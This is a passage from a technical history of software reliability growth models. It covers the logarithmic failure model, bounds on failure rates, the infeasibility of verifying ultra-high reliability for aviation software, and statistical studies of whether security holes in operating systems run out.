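During the long period when testing has lasted much longer than 1/φmax but much less than 1/φmin, the first exponential is practically 1 and the second is practically 0, so the intensity is close to g/τ. The logarithmic model's intensity is close to 1/(θτ) after a long test, so θ is about 1/g.

After 1,000 hours of testing, the testers have probably found the faults that cause failures much more often than once in 1,000 hours. Faults that cause failures much less often contribute little, so most failures at that point come from faults with rates near one in 1,000 hours. After 10,000 hours, most failures come from a different group of faults, which is about as large but causes failures a tenth as often.

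For example, suppose g is 50 and the rates run from 0.2 per hour down to 2×10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 57,000 years. The highest rate is a hundred million times the lowest, which is 18.4 factors of e, so the program has about 921 faults. Its initial intensity is 10 failures per hour. The table compares this program with the logarithmic model that has the same initial intensity and θ = 0.02, as in the earlier worked example.

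| CPU hours | Hours between failures, 921 faults | Hours between failures, logarithmic | Faults found, of 921 | Expected failures, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 66 | 55 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 179 | 152 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 409 | 380 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20,000 | 639 | 610 |
| 100 million | 2.4 million | 2.0 million | 860 | 841 |
| 10 billion | practically no more failures | 200 million | 921 | 1,071 |

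The two intensities differ somewhat in the first few hours, which leaves a gap of about 29 failures in the totals. After that they are practically the same for millions of hours. The finite program eventually runs out of faults, but long after anyone would have stopped using it. At 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years on one processor, its intensity is still only 18 percent below the logarithmic model's.

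By 100 hours the intensity has fallen by 95 percent, although four fifths of the faults are still in the program. Finding half of all the original faults takes about three years of running, and finding nine tenths takes more than 5,000 years.

Miller showed which collection of faults gives the logarithmic model exactly. The even spread must continue forever towards lower rates, and at the upper end the faults must thin out gradually instead of stopping at a highest rate. In the example, the number of faults at each rate φ must be multiplied by e^(−5φ), the chance that a fault with that rate survives five hours of testing. The model therefore describes a program that someone has tested and repaired for five hours before observation begins.

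### Why the data cannot settle it

If the rarest faults in the example had a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour instead of 2×10⁻⁹, the program would have 576 faults instead of 921. After 10,000 hours, the testers would expect to have found one fewer fault. If they restored the faults and repeated the test, chance alone would typically change the number found by about 6. They can therefore learn almost nothing from the record about whether the program started with 576 faults, 921 or infinitely many.

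Miller made the same point about whole models by placing the best-known ones in a single family, in which a shape parameter, α, sets how unequal the faults are. When α is very large, the faults are almost equal, as in the basic model. Smaller positive values give Littlewood's 1981 model, which has a finite number of unequal faults. The logarithmic model is the case α = 0, and the number of faults is infinite both there and at negative values.

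The expected number of failures changes smoothly as α falls to zero. With α = 0.01 and the other settings from the example, the program has 5,000 faults and should fail 258 times in its first 1,000 hours. With α = 0, it has infinitely many faults and should fail 265 times. Miller concluded that failure data from a limited period show no sharp boundary between finite and infinite models. He thought that even if a program followed Littlewood's model, the logarithmic model might fit its data better than Littlewood's own formula would. He suggested treating all the models as one, the "J-M-G-O-L-M-O-D-C Model", after the initials of their inventors. Li and colleagues later found near-ties between bounded and unbounded models, as this result would lead one to expect.

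### Evidence for an even spread

Nagel and Skrivan's experiments gave Miller a reason to expect fault rates to be spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The rates they measured fell in an approximately geometric sequence, each about d times the one before. Such a sequence has 1/ln(1/d) faults for every factor of e in the rate, and θ is about ln(1/d).

Stefan Wagner, of the Technical University of Munich, and Helmut Fischer, of Siemens, built a model directly on such a sequence because older Siemens telecommunications projects had shown the same pattern. Wagner and Fischer (2006), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, measure time in "incidents", each of which is one task that a user carries out. The most troublesome fault has a probability p₁ of causing a failure in an incident, and the n-th has

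pₙ = p₁dⁿ⁻¹.

In the Siemens projects, d was between 0.92 and 0.96, which corresponds to a θ between 0.08 and 0.04. For comparison, θ was 0.023 for System 1 and about 1.1 for Nagel and colleagues' small satellite program. If d is 0.94, the 300th fault is about a hundred million times rarer than the first, so a few hundred faults are enough to produce a very wide spread of failure rates.

Wagner and Fischer compared their model's forecasts with those of four others, including the logarithmic model, on three of Musa's records and two sets of Siemens field-trial data. Their model was not the best on any project, but it was the most consistent. An older model by Littlewood and John Verrall was very accurate on most projects, but its error on one Siemens project was about six times the true total, and Wagner and Fischer left that result out of the combined comparison. Five data sets are too few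 to rank the models, but the results show that a geometric sequence can produce useful forecasts outside the laboratory.

Wagner and Fischer assumed infinitely many faults because updates and faulty repairs add new ones. Their software could not sum over infinitely many faults, so they cut the sum off at a maximum number, which they conceded was in a sense a third parameter.

Repairs that introduce faults could keep the failure count growing forever only if each repair added at least one new fault on average. Malaiya and colleagues estimate that debugging introduces about 5 percent of faults, and at that rate 100 original faults lead to about 105 in all.

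### An argument from physics

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), the physicists Robert Brady and Robin Ball and the computer scientist Ross Anderson tried to show that large programs must behave this way. They wanted to explain why the failure rate of a large system falls only as k/t, for some constant k, even though the chance that a single fault survives t tests falls exponentially.

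They started from a resemblance between two formulas. A fault that causes a failure in a proportion E of tests survives t tests with probability e^(−Et). In physics, the relative probability of finding a particle in a state of energy E at temperature T is e^(−E/T), in suitable units. The formulas match if T is 1/t, so running more tests is like lowering the temperature. Faults that cause frequent failures disappear early, just as high-energy states empty first during cooling.

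Part of the argument needs no physics. Let the program start with N₀ faults, and let its failure rate never rise. If the rate after t tests is E(t), it was at least that high in every earlier test, so the testers have found at least tE(t) faults. They can't have found more than N₀. Therefore

E(t) ≤ N₀/t.

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield had meanwhile published a tighter limit in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996). A fault with rate φ contributes φe^(−φt) to the expected failure rate after a time t. This contribution is largest when φ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), so the expected rate with N₀ faults cannot exceed N₀/(et). For the program with 921 faults, the limit after 100 hours is 3.4 failures per hour, nearly seven times the expected rate of 0.5.

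Brady and colleagues go further and argue that the failure rate of a large system stays close to k/t for a very long time, from when tests far outnumber faults until the number of tests approaches the number of possible inputs. The fault rates that produce this curve are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, with k in place of g.

This part is less convincing, because the limits show that reliability cannot be worse than a certain level but allow it to be much better. A program with 1,000 equal faults obeys both limits, and its failure rate soon falls exponentially, far below k/t. As evidence that large programs are not like this, Brady and colleagues cite the difficulty of debugging them and Adams's figures for IBM products. By their reading, the faults in Adams's data approach an even spread at the lowest rates but not at higher ones.

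They also make two points that affect what the curve means for safety. The constant k depends on how much of the program's input range the testers cover. When a program that has passed its tests goes to another tester who uses it differently, important faults often turn up quickly.

They also point out that the equations apply to any one type of fault, such as those that could kill someone, if there are enough of them. If a tenth of the 921 faults were dangerous and had the same spread of rates as the rest, dangerous failures would remain a tenth of all failures throughout testing. There would be a dangerous failure every 20 hours after 100 hours of testing, and one every 2,000 hours after 10,000 hours.

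### Harder faults and better-aimed tests

Malaiya and colleagues had reached the logarithm in 1993 by a different route, which starts with a finite number of faults. If N faults remain after τ hours, they wrote the rate of finding them as

dN/dτ = −(K/T)N.

Here T is the time the processor would need to run every instruction once. K is the fault exposure ratio, which measures how easily testing finds an average remaining fault. If K is constant, the equation leads to the basic model.

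They identified two reasons why K should change. Testers who choose inputs at random find the easy faults first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and K should fall. Malaiya and colleagues calculated this decline for an invented mix of easy and hard faults, and found that a simple formula described it well enough:

K = K(0)/(1 + aτ),

where a depends on the mix.

The second effect works the other way, because real testers don't choose inputs at random. When few faults are left, they look for situations nobody has tried. In the extreme case, they would keep finding faults at a constant rate however few remained, and K would be proportional to 1/N.

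Malaiya and colleagues then assumed that the two effects multiply. With a constant c,

K = c/[N(1 + aτ)].

When this replaces K in the first equation, N cancels:

dN/dτ = −(c/T)/(1 + aτ).

The number of faults found by time τ is therefore

N(0) − N(τ) = (c/aT) ln(1 + aτ).

This is the logarithmic model, with a in the place of λ0θ and c/(aT) in the place of 1/θ.

If a program has a finite number of faults, the formula must fail once the testers have found them all. In an example from Malaiya and colleagues, a program has 200 faults and the testers find 60 ln(1 + τ) of them by time τ. The formula reaches 200 at τ = 27, when it still predicts about two more faults per unit of time even though none are left.

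In the lecture slides *Software Reliability Growth*, Malaiya (2020) states that the logarithmic model applies while the expected number of failures is below the initial number of faults. Malaiya considers this condition "practically always satisfied" and calls the term "infinite-faults-model" misleading. This is right for the program with 921 faults, where the logarithmic formula predicts 921 failures only after about 500 million hours. It is a less safe assumption for a small program with few rare faults, where the expected number of failures could reach the number of faults during an ordinary test.

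To check whether K changes in this way, Malaiya and colleagues examined 13 data sets from the United States and Japan. As testing removed faults, K rose in seven of them, fell and then rose in four, fell in one, and showed no clear trend in one. The turning points came at about 2 to 4 faults per thousand instructions. Five of the data sets came from versions of one small student compiler project, with 21 to 27 faults each.

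Calculating K requires the number of remaining faults, which nobody knew, so Malaiya and colleagues assumed that about a tenth were left when each test ended. This assumption could have produced some of the rise. In the program with 921 faults, for example, testers have found 179 after 100 hours of random testing. An analyst who assumed that these were nine tenths of the total would estimate that the program started with about 198.

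| CPU hours | Failures per hour per remaining fault, true | The same, if a tenth of the faults are assumed to be left at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.025 |

The true figure is proportional to K and falls throughout. The analyst's figure falls and then rises, even though the tests are undirected. Testers probably do become more directed over time, but these data are weak evidence of how much that matters.

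If the logarithm comes from the spread of fault rates, failures should keep following it after release, while customers use the program and programmers repair it. If it depends partly on how testers choose their inputs, the pattern should change at release, because customers aren't looking for faults. Malaiya and colleagues expected the remaining faults to appear much less often in use than in the last phase of testing.

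### Whether anything justifies a logarithm

Kreinovich, Swenson and Elentukh (1994), in *Interval Approach to Testing Software*, derived the formula without any assumption about faults. Some programmers find twenty faults by reading the code before they run it, and others find the same faults by running it. The choice of model should not depend on where the count begins. They considered formulas for the time of the n-th failure, t(n), that contain two adjustable constants. If leaving out the first failure must give a formula of the same kind, then

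t(n + 1) = A + B·t(n)

for some A and B. The only solutions are a straight line, for a program that isn't improving, and an exponential curve, which is the logarithmic model with time written as a function of failures.

The result depends heavily on what Kreinovich and colleagues chose to hold fixed. The basic model also keeps its form if some early failures go uncounted, but with a lower ceiling on the number of failures, and they did not let that ceiling vary. When they instead required that the choice of model not depend on what counts as one fault, they obtained the basic model and a power law.

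Some engineers still objected in 2011 that the logarithm had no basis. They argued that a radioactive element decays exponentially for a known physical reason, but that no comparable mechanism exists for software, and that no program has infinitely many faults. They relied on work by Thomas Downs of the University of Queensland. In *An Approach to the Modeling of Software Testing with Some Applications* (1985), Downs studied programs in which some parts run more often than others. If testers exercise two parts of a program at different rates, a graph of the failure rate against the number of repairs consists of two nearly straight stretches with different slopes. The graph for a larger program would have more stretches, but never infinitely many.

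Downs's later results fit the logarithmic model better than this objection suggests. Downs (1986), in *Extensions to an approach to the modeling of software testing*, found that treating all parts of a program as running equally often was a poor assumption, and that a model with unequal use performed very well on three sets of failure data. Unequal use is one reason Musa and Okumoto's assumption is plausible.

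The expected number of failures can also grow almost logarithmically when the faults have only a few different rates. Suppose the 921 faults have nine rates, each a tenth of the one before, with about 100 faults at each rate. Except near the two ends of the range, the failure intensity stays within 12 percent of a smooth curve proportional to 1/τ. Few failure records are long enough to show a difference of that size.

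The model therefore has a mechanism, and it resembles radioactive decay more than the objection implies. Each fault disappears exponentially, like a single radioactive element, but a mixture of faults with widely different rates declines much more slowly. Why the rates should be evenly spread is still an open question.

The logarithmic model may fit partly because a fault causes a failure only when several things happen together. A user has to choose a certain feature, the program has to reach the faulty instruction, and the data have to take certain values. The fault's rate is then a product of many factors, and its logarithm is a sum. Sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. The top of a wide bell curve is fairly flat, so the logarithms of the rates look evenly spread over a limited range. Below that range faults become scarcer, and the failure intensity should eventually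 fall faster than the logarithmic model predicts.

The number of faults is finite, as the objection says, but extending the last straight stretch of the graph is not a safe way to estimate it. That method assumes that all the remaining faults are equally likely to cause a failure. In the program with 921 faults, the line drawn at 100 hours implies 50 more failures, although 742 faults remain. At 10,000 hours it again implies 50, although 512 remain. For any given failure intensity and rate of decline, the number of remaining faults is smallest if they are all equally likely to cause a failure, so the straight line gives a minimum rather than a likely number.

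The failure record puts no upper limit on the number of faults, because any number of extremely rare ones could be present without affecting it. Miller argued in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (1991) that basing predictions on a single family of formulas cannot be justified. With Ariela Sofer, Miller developed a method that assumes only that the failure intensity falls in a way that a collection of faults could produce. It calculates the highest and lowest continuations of the fitted curve, which agree equally well with the past.

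The range between them widens the further ahead one looks. At 100 hours, the program with 921 faults has an intensity of 0.5 failures per hour, falling by 0.005 per hour each hour. If those two figures were known exactly, the expected number of failures would be between 4.8 and 5 over the next 10 hours, but could be anywhere from 50 to 500 over the next 1,000.

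## 1993–1996: what testing can show about very rare failures

Aircraft makers may have to keep catastrophic failures down to 10⁻⁹ per flying hour, or one in about 114,000 years of flight. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) quotes the requirement for commercial aircraft that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. The target is so low because fleets are large. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of failures is 0.09.

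Someone who calls such software safe may mean that it has no faults left, that its failure intensity is below a target, or that it will fail rarely enough over its service life. The logarithmic model leads to a different answer for each of these.

### Three meanings of safe

The logarithmic model rules out a program free of faults, because it implies that another failure is certain to occur eventually. This certainty comes from the formula, so a good fit is not evidence that a particular program will always have another fault.

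A target for failure intensity is different, because the model allows a team to reach any target above zero. After long testing, the time between failures is close to θτ, so

λ ≈ 1/(θτ).

For a given θ, the intensity then depends only on how long the team has tested. With θ = 0.02, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 1/(0.02 × 10⁻⁹) = 5×10¹⁰ hours of testing. That is 5.7 million years on one processor, and over 500 times the flying hours of the whole fleet in the example. A program with fewer faults at each rate would have a larger θ, but even θ = 1 requires a billion hours.

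The expected number of failures in service depends on the ratio of service hours to testing hours. Suppose the team tests for τ hours and all copies then run for a combined L hours. If repairs stop at release, the intensity stays at 1/(θτ) and the expected number of failures is L/(θτ). If programmers keep repairing every copy, the expected number is (1/θ) ln(1 + L/τ). The table gives both for θ = 0.02.

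| Service hours ÷ test hours | Expected failures, repairs stop | Expected failures, repairs continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 35 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 231 |

To have a 95 percent chance of no failures, a product can be in service for only about a thousandth as long as it was tested. Most products run far longer in customers' hands than in testing. Continued repairs help a great deal in the last row, but only because programmers remove faults after users have encountered them.

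### When only some failures are dangerous

The aviation target covers catastrophic failures, while a θ of 0.02 describes failures of every kind. Musa and Ackerman suggest that a supplier's support staff sort the failures that customers report and divide the overall intensity among the severity classes. If a constant share s of all failures is catastrophic, the expected number of catastrophic failures is

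(s/θ) ln(1 + λ0θτ).

This is also a logarithmic curve, with decay parameter θ/s. If one failure in a hundred is catastrophic, the required test time falls from 5×10¹⁰ hours to 5×10⁸. In a period of service as long as the test, the software would then have on average 0.5 catastrophic failures without repairs, or 0.35 with repairs. In a period a hundred times as long, it would have 50 without repairs, or 2.3 with repairs.

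The share of failures that are catastrophic is hard to measure when it is small. If a test produces 136 failures and none is catastrophic, the team can say with 95 percent confidence only that the share is below about 2.2 percent.

The share of failures that are dangerous may also change during testing. Code that handles emergencies rarely runs, so its faults tend to survive a test, and they may be the ones that matter most. If a tenth of the faults with rates below 0.001 per hour in the earlier 921-fault program are dangerous, and no others are, then dangerous failures make up 0.05 percent of the total at the start. After 10,000 hours they make up about 10 percent, because the common, harmless faults have gone. Overall intensity has fallen two-thousandfold, but the intensity of dangerous failures has fallen only tenfold. A manager who assumed a constant share would have underestimated the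 intensity of dangerous failures by a factor of 200.

The share could fall instead, for example if testers concentrate on hazardous situations. A curve fitted to all the failures together would not show either change.

### Extrapolating to one failure in a billion hours

Two groups worked out in 1993 what such targets imply. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the direct method is to run the finished program and wait for it to fail. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission means about 10 billion hours between failures. Ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

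A growth model seems to offer a shortcut, since it forecasts the failure rate after the latest repair before anyone has observed it. Butler and Finelli tried this with the six programs from Nagel and Skrivan's first study. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each program's failure probability, which assumes that every repair cuts the probability by the same proportion. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 in the first version to 0.0008 in the sixth, and the fitted line showed each repair cutting it by about three-quarters.

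A flight controller might process 10 inputs a second, so the target becomes a failure probability of 2.78×10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line reaches it after 23 repairs. But programmers can't make the 23rd repair until the program fails for the 23rd time, and by then the predicted failure probability is so low that the average wait for that failure is about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait before the last repair would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

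The shortcut saves little time because the forecast extends only one repair beyond the observations. If a program fails once in a thousand years, testers will wait about a thousand years for the next fault, and repairing it makes the program perhaps four times as reliable. The logarithmic formula gives a similar result, with about 800,000 years needed to reach this target when θ is 1.4, which matches the slope of the line.

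The line also implies that each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value, but the program's last three recorded repairs each cut it only to about two thirds. At that slower rate, the program would need 65 more repairs instead of 18.

Faster testing helps, but not enough for most of these systems. Butler and Finelli considered a slower controller that receives one input a minute, and supposed that testers could run its inputs a thousand times faster than real time. Getting to the last repair needed for 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would still take between 19 and 66 years.

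The arithmetic assumes that the line stays straight far below any failure rate in the data. Butler and Finelli see little reason to trust this, since experiments can compare models only at rates where programs fail often enough to provide data. A model that does worse at those rates might do better at very low ones, and no experiment could show it. The choice of model matters because, in the earlier worked examples, the basic model reaches 10⁻⁹ per hour after 230 hours and the logarithmic model after 5×10¹⁰ hours.

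Littlewood had been raising the question since the 1980s. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, recalls him asking about Airbus's figure of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure of its computerised flight controls: "how exactly did you turn that requirement into a claimed fact?" The formal version of his doubt is in Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They take a program that has run for T₀ hours without failing, and start from the belief that every failure rate is equally likely. A program with the rate λ would stay quiet for that long with probability e^(−λT₀), so high rates become implausible. Averaging the chance of a further quiet period t over the rates, weighted by how plausible each one now is, gives

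R = T₀/(T₀ + t).

A program that has run for T₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another T₀. To have a 99 percent chance of completing the example fleet's 90 million hours without failure, it would first need about 9 billion failure-free hours.

This formula has a close relative in the logarithmic model. After long testing, the model's probability of a further time x without failure is

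R = [τ/(τ + x)]^(1/θ),

which has the same form as Littlewood and Strigini's result when θ = 1. The clocks differ, because T₀ counts only the time since the last failure and τ counts the whole test. But two quite different arguments, one about repairs and one about ignorance of a fixed failure rate, both imply that past running supports confidence over a future period of roughly the same length at best.

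Butler and Finelli quote an earlier paper in which Littlewood calls growth models "useless in the face of such ultra-high reliability requirements". He accepted that a program might reach such a level, but objected that nobody could confirm it in an acceptable time.

### What a finite number of faults buys

The logarithmic model does without a count of faults. Someone willing to state one can get a guarantee in return, which is the purpose of Bishop and Bloomfield's limit of 1996. After T hours of testing, a fault does most harm if its rate is 1/T, because faults with higher rates have probably gone and those with lower rates seldom cause failures. With N faults, the expected failure intensity is at most

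N/(eT).

The limit is the same however the fault rates are spread and however many failures the testers have seen. It requires a stable pattern of use and perfect repairs that leave the other faults' rates unchanged. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, allow for poor diagnosis by multiplying the limit by d, the number of failures it takes to get a repair right.

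Meeting a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour then takes up to 370 million hours of testing for each fault. Like the logarithmic model's intensity, the limit falls only in inverse proportion to testing time. It is lower than the model's 1/(θT) only if N is less than e/θ, which is 136 faults when θ is 0.02. For a large program, the guarantee that comes from knowing the number of faults is finite may therefore be weaker than the logarithmic model's prediction.

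A small count is much more useful. Bishop and Bloomfield also worked out the lowest possible chance of running for a further time t without failure. With one fault it is

R = 1 − [t/(T + t)] × [T/(T + t)]^(T/t),

and with N faults it is this quantity raised to the power N. If the program has at most one fault, and only a one-in-ten chance of having it, the expected count is 0.1 and the second term shrinks to a tenth. The table compares these limits with Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a test without failures.

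| Further running ÷ test | 0.1 faults expected | 1 fault | 5 faults | Littlewood and Strigini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.928 | 0.285 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.055 | 0.0000005 | 0.01 |

The values in the column for 0.1 faults never fall below 0.9, however long the program runs, because there is a 90 percent chance that no fault exists. Only dangerous faults need to be counted. Bishop and Bloomfield report that in some safety-related systems 3 to 10 percent of faults were hazardous, so a program with ten faults might have between 0.3 and 1 hazardous fault on average.

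The difficulty is justifying such a number, which has to come from outside the failure record, for example from experience with similar programs. Bishop and Bloomfield concede that this is hardest for expected counts below one, where the benefit is greatest. They suggest testing as though there were one fault, even when there is good reason to think there are none.

They later found a tighter limit for programs whose fault rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, the limit becomes

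N/(√(2π) σT),

where σ is the width of the curve. For IBM and Stratus products, with σ between 2.6 and 3.5, it is 2.4 to 3.2 times lower than N/(eT). N/(√(2π)σ) is also the number of faults for each factor of e in the rate at the top of the bell. The new limit is therefore the logarithmic model's long-run intensity, with θ equal to one divided by that number. For faults spread in this way, a logarithmic curve with the right θ is a worst case.

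### Evidence from outside the failure record

Airliners entered service without a billion hours of testing, and Strigini describes scheduled air transport as remarkably safe. Certifiers relied on the checks of requirements, code and tests that the aviation guidance calls for, rather than on a fitted curve. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that the guidance does not endorse methods that predict software reliability from development data, because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Software at the most critical of the guidance's four levels has to meet 71 objectives, and software at the least critical has to meet 26.

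Rushby and colleagues tried to explain how such checks can support a claim about failures. Let p be the probability that the program has no faults that could cause the failures in question, and q the probability that a faulty program fails on any one flight. The chance of n flights without failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. If the checks justify a p of 0.99, the chance that a whole fleet completes its lifetime without failure is at least 99 percent. The logarithmic model cannot use this evidence, because it gives a fault-free program a probability of zero from the start.

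Flight tests without failure strengthen the case because they make large values of q less likely. Nobody knows how q is distributed, so Rushby and colleagues use the least favourable distribution, taken from *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013). With p = 0.9 and 1,000 flights without failure, the chance of another 9,000 without failure is at least 93 percent. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which uses only the flights, gives 10 percent.

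A thousand test flights are still few compared with the more than 62 million flights the Airbus A320 family had made by 2014. Rushby and colleagues argue that a certifier needs confidence only in, say, the first six months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in a longer period with more aircraft. This seems a fair description of how confidence in an aircraft grows, though some of the evidence comes from early flights that carry passengers.

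The weak point is p, the probability that a system will never fail. Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it by asking certifiers how many of a hundred similar systems would ever fail, or by counting systems in use that had never failed, and they acknowledged weaknesses in both methods. Establishing a p of at least 0.99 by counting, with 95 percent confidence, would require about 300 comparable systems without a single failure.

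Mathematical proof can raise p if the program is simple enough, but it shows only that the program matches its specification, which may itself be wrong. Simple designs also help when a system needs several layers of protection. Engineers had hoped that programs written by separate teams to do the same job would fail independently, so that their small failure probabilities could be multiplied. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that if joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably reveal none.

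Littlewood and John Rushby proposed pairing a complex program with a much simpler one that might be perfect. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the calculation is simple. If the complex program fails on one demand in 10,000 and the simple one has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. Testing can support the first figure, and proof or inspection can support the second. Multiplying the figures assumes that the complex program's failures are independent of whether the simple program has a fault. This assumption is easier to defend than independence between the failures of two faulty programs.

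Assessors rarely have beliefs precise enough to specify a complete probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only the beliefs they can defend and uses the worst distribution consistent with those beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed an early version, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for forecasting future demands.

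For example, suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a protection system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, and assumes nothing else. Before any testing, the system's chance of handling the next 1,000 demands could be as low as 0.81 under this belief. After 1,000 successes, Salako and Muhammad's solution raises this minimum to 0.88. More successes can't raise it above 0.905, the chance for a system with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 demands, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that rate. Salako and Muhammad also warn that the worst case for one question may not be the worst for another.

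These calculations usually assume that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a nuclear plant's protection system and found that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic. If successes tend to come in runs, a system with an unacceptable failure probability may easily pass a long test.

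Some systems allow a direct demonstration. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Systems that act rarely are the best candidates. Butler and Finelli's target is 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission. By their arithmetic, even at that target, testers could expect to see a failure within 16 days if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. They caution that slow systems usually take much longer to test, and that a flight controller can't be slowed down to make testing easier.

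Recent work uses evidence from earlier versions and other conditions of use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which each period without failure justifies a slightly bolder next step. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle's software moves to new conditions after operating safely elsewhere. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, the assessor can be at least 84 percent confident that the software meets its target. Another 1,000 from the old conditions raise this to 90 percent, but further scenarios from the old conditions add almost nothing.

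## 2005–2026: whether security holes run out

The calculations for very rare failures depend on how often a system receives the inputs that trigger its faults. If only one input in a trillion triggers a fault, ordinary users will almost never encounter it. But some faults are security holes, which let an outsider steal data or take over a machine. An attacker can search for the triggering input and send it repeatedly. The danger of a hole therefore depends on how hard it is to find, rather than on how rare its trigger is in the operational profile.

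Researchers who apply growth models to security count each discovery of a hole as a failure. The natural measure of execution time is then the effort people and machines spend searching.

Attackers have an easier task than defenders. Ross Anderson had argued that a large number of rare holes favours the attacker, who needs to find only one while the defender must find them all, as Rescorla recounts in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper that became a journal article in 2005. In the logarithmic model this advantage has a simple formula. Suppose defenders search for τ hours and repair everything they find, and an attacker then searches for x hours by the same methods. If τ is large, the attacker should find

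(1/θ) ln(1 + x/τ)

new holes on average. With θ = 0.02, an attacker who spends a tenth as much effort as the defenders finds 4.8. One who spends a hundredth as much finds 0.5, which is a 39 percent chance of at least one. Only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so a longer search doesn't help the defenders if the attacker's search grows in proportion.

### Rescorla's test for depletion

Rescorla asked whether the work of finding security holes leaves noticeably fewer for attackers. If the number hardly falls, an attacker would probably never have found the particular hole that a researcher reports. Publishing the fix then does harm, because it tells attackers about the hole before many users have installed the fix.

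Rescorla used the May 2003 version of ICAT, a US government database, and began with four operating-system releases: Windows NT 4.0 with 111 holes, Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39. Neither a straight-line fit nor the exponential decline of the Goel–Okumoto model showed a significant downward trend in any release, and the exponential fit failed for Windows NT. Rescorla then grouped holes by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

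Pooling all 1,391 usable holes produced a downward curve, with a half-life of roughly two and a half years and a ceiling of 1,521 holes. Rescorla distrusted this curve because a program released in 2000 could not yet have any five-year-old holes, which made old holes look scarcer than they were. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

The test had two weaknesses. Rescorla considered only two possibilities, that the number of holes was finite or that the software was not improving, but in the logarithmic model software improves even though the number of holes has no limit. The decline that the model predicts would also have been very hard to detect with only 39 holes. If people had already searched FreeBSD's code for five years before version 4.0 and kept up the same pace afterwards, the model would put about 22 holes in the first half of the record and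 17 in the second, a difference that chance alone often produces.

### Seven models on OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter looked for a decline in OpenBSD, where they thought one most likely. OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority, and its complete source history is public. The study covers fifteen versions, from 2.3 to 3.7, and runs from 19 May 1998 to 17 November 2005. They found 140 holes and traced each one back through the source code to the version in which it first appeared. They called the 87 holes already present in version 2.3 foundational and analysed them separately, so that holes in new code could not hide a decline in the old.

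Reports of foundational holes fell significantly, from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. But the decline was slow, and half the holes went undiscovered for more than 2.6 years.

Ozment and Schechter then tried seven growth models. Only Musa's logarithmic model both fitted the data and predicted each next report acceptably. In the fitted model, the rate of reports fell from 0.051 a day to 0.024, or from one every 20 days to one every 42.

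These figures are consistent with one another. The 86 intervals between reports average 29.1 days, for a total of 2,503 days. A logarithmic curve that falls from 0.051 to 0.024 over that time has a θ of about 0.0088 and predicts 85.5 reports. The same curve would also fit a program that people had already searched at the same pace for about six years before the record begins. That is plausible, because OpenBSD inherited its code from the older NetBSD, and its developers had thoroughly audited it before version 2.2.

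Ozment and Schechter also say that, according to the model, 67.6 percent of the foundational holes had been found. That implies a total of about 129, but the logarithmic model predicts no finite total. The fitted curve reaches 129 in about 2011 and keeps rising.

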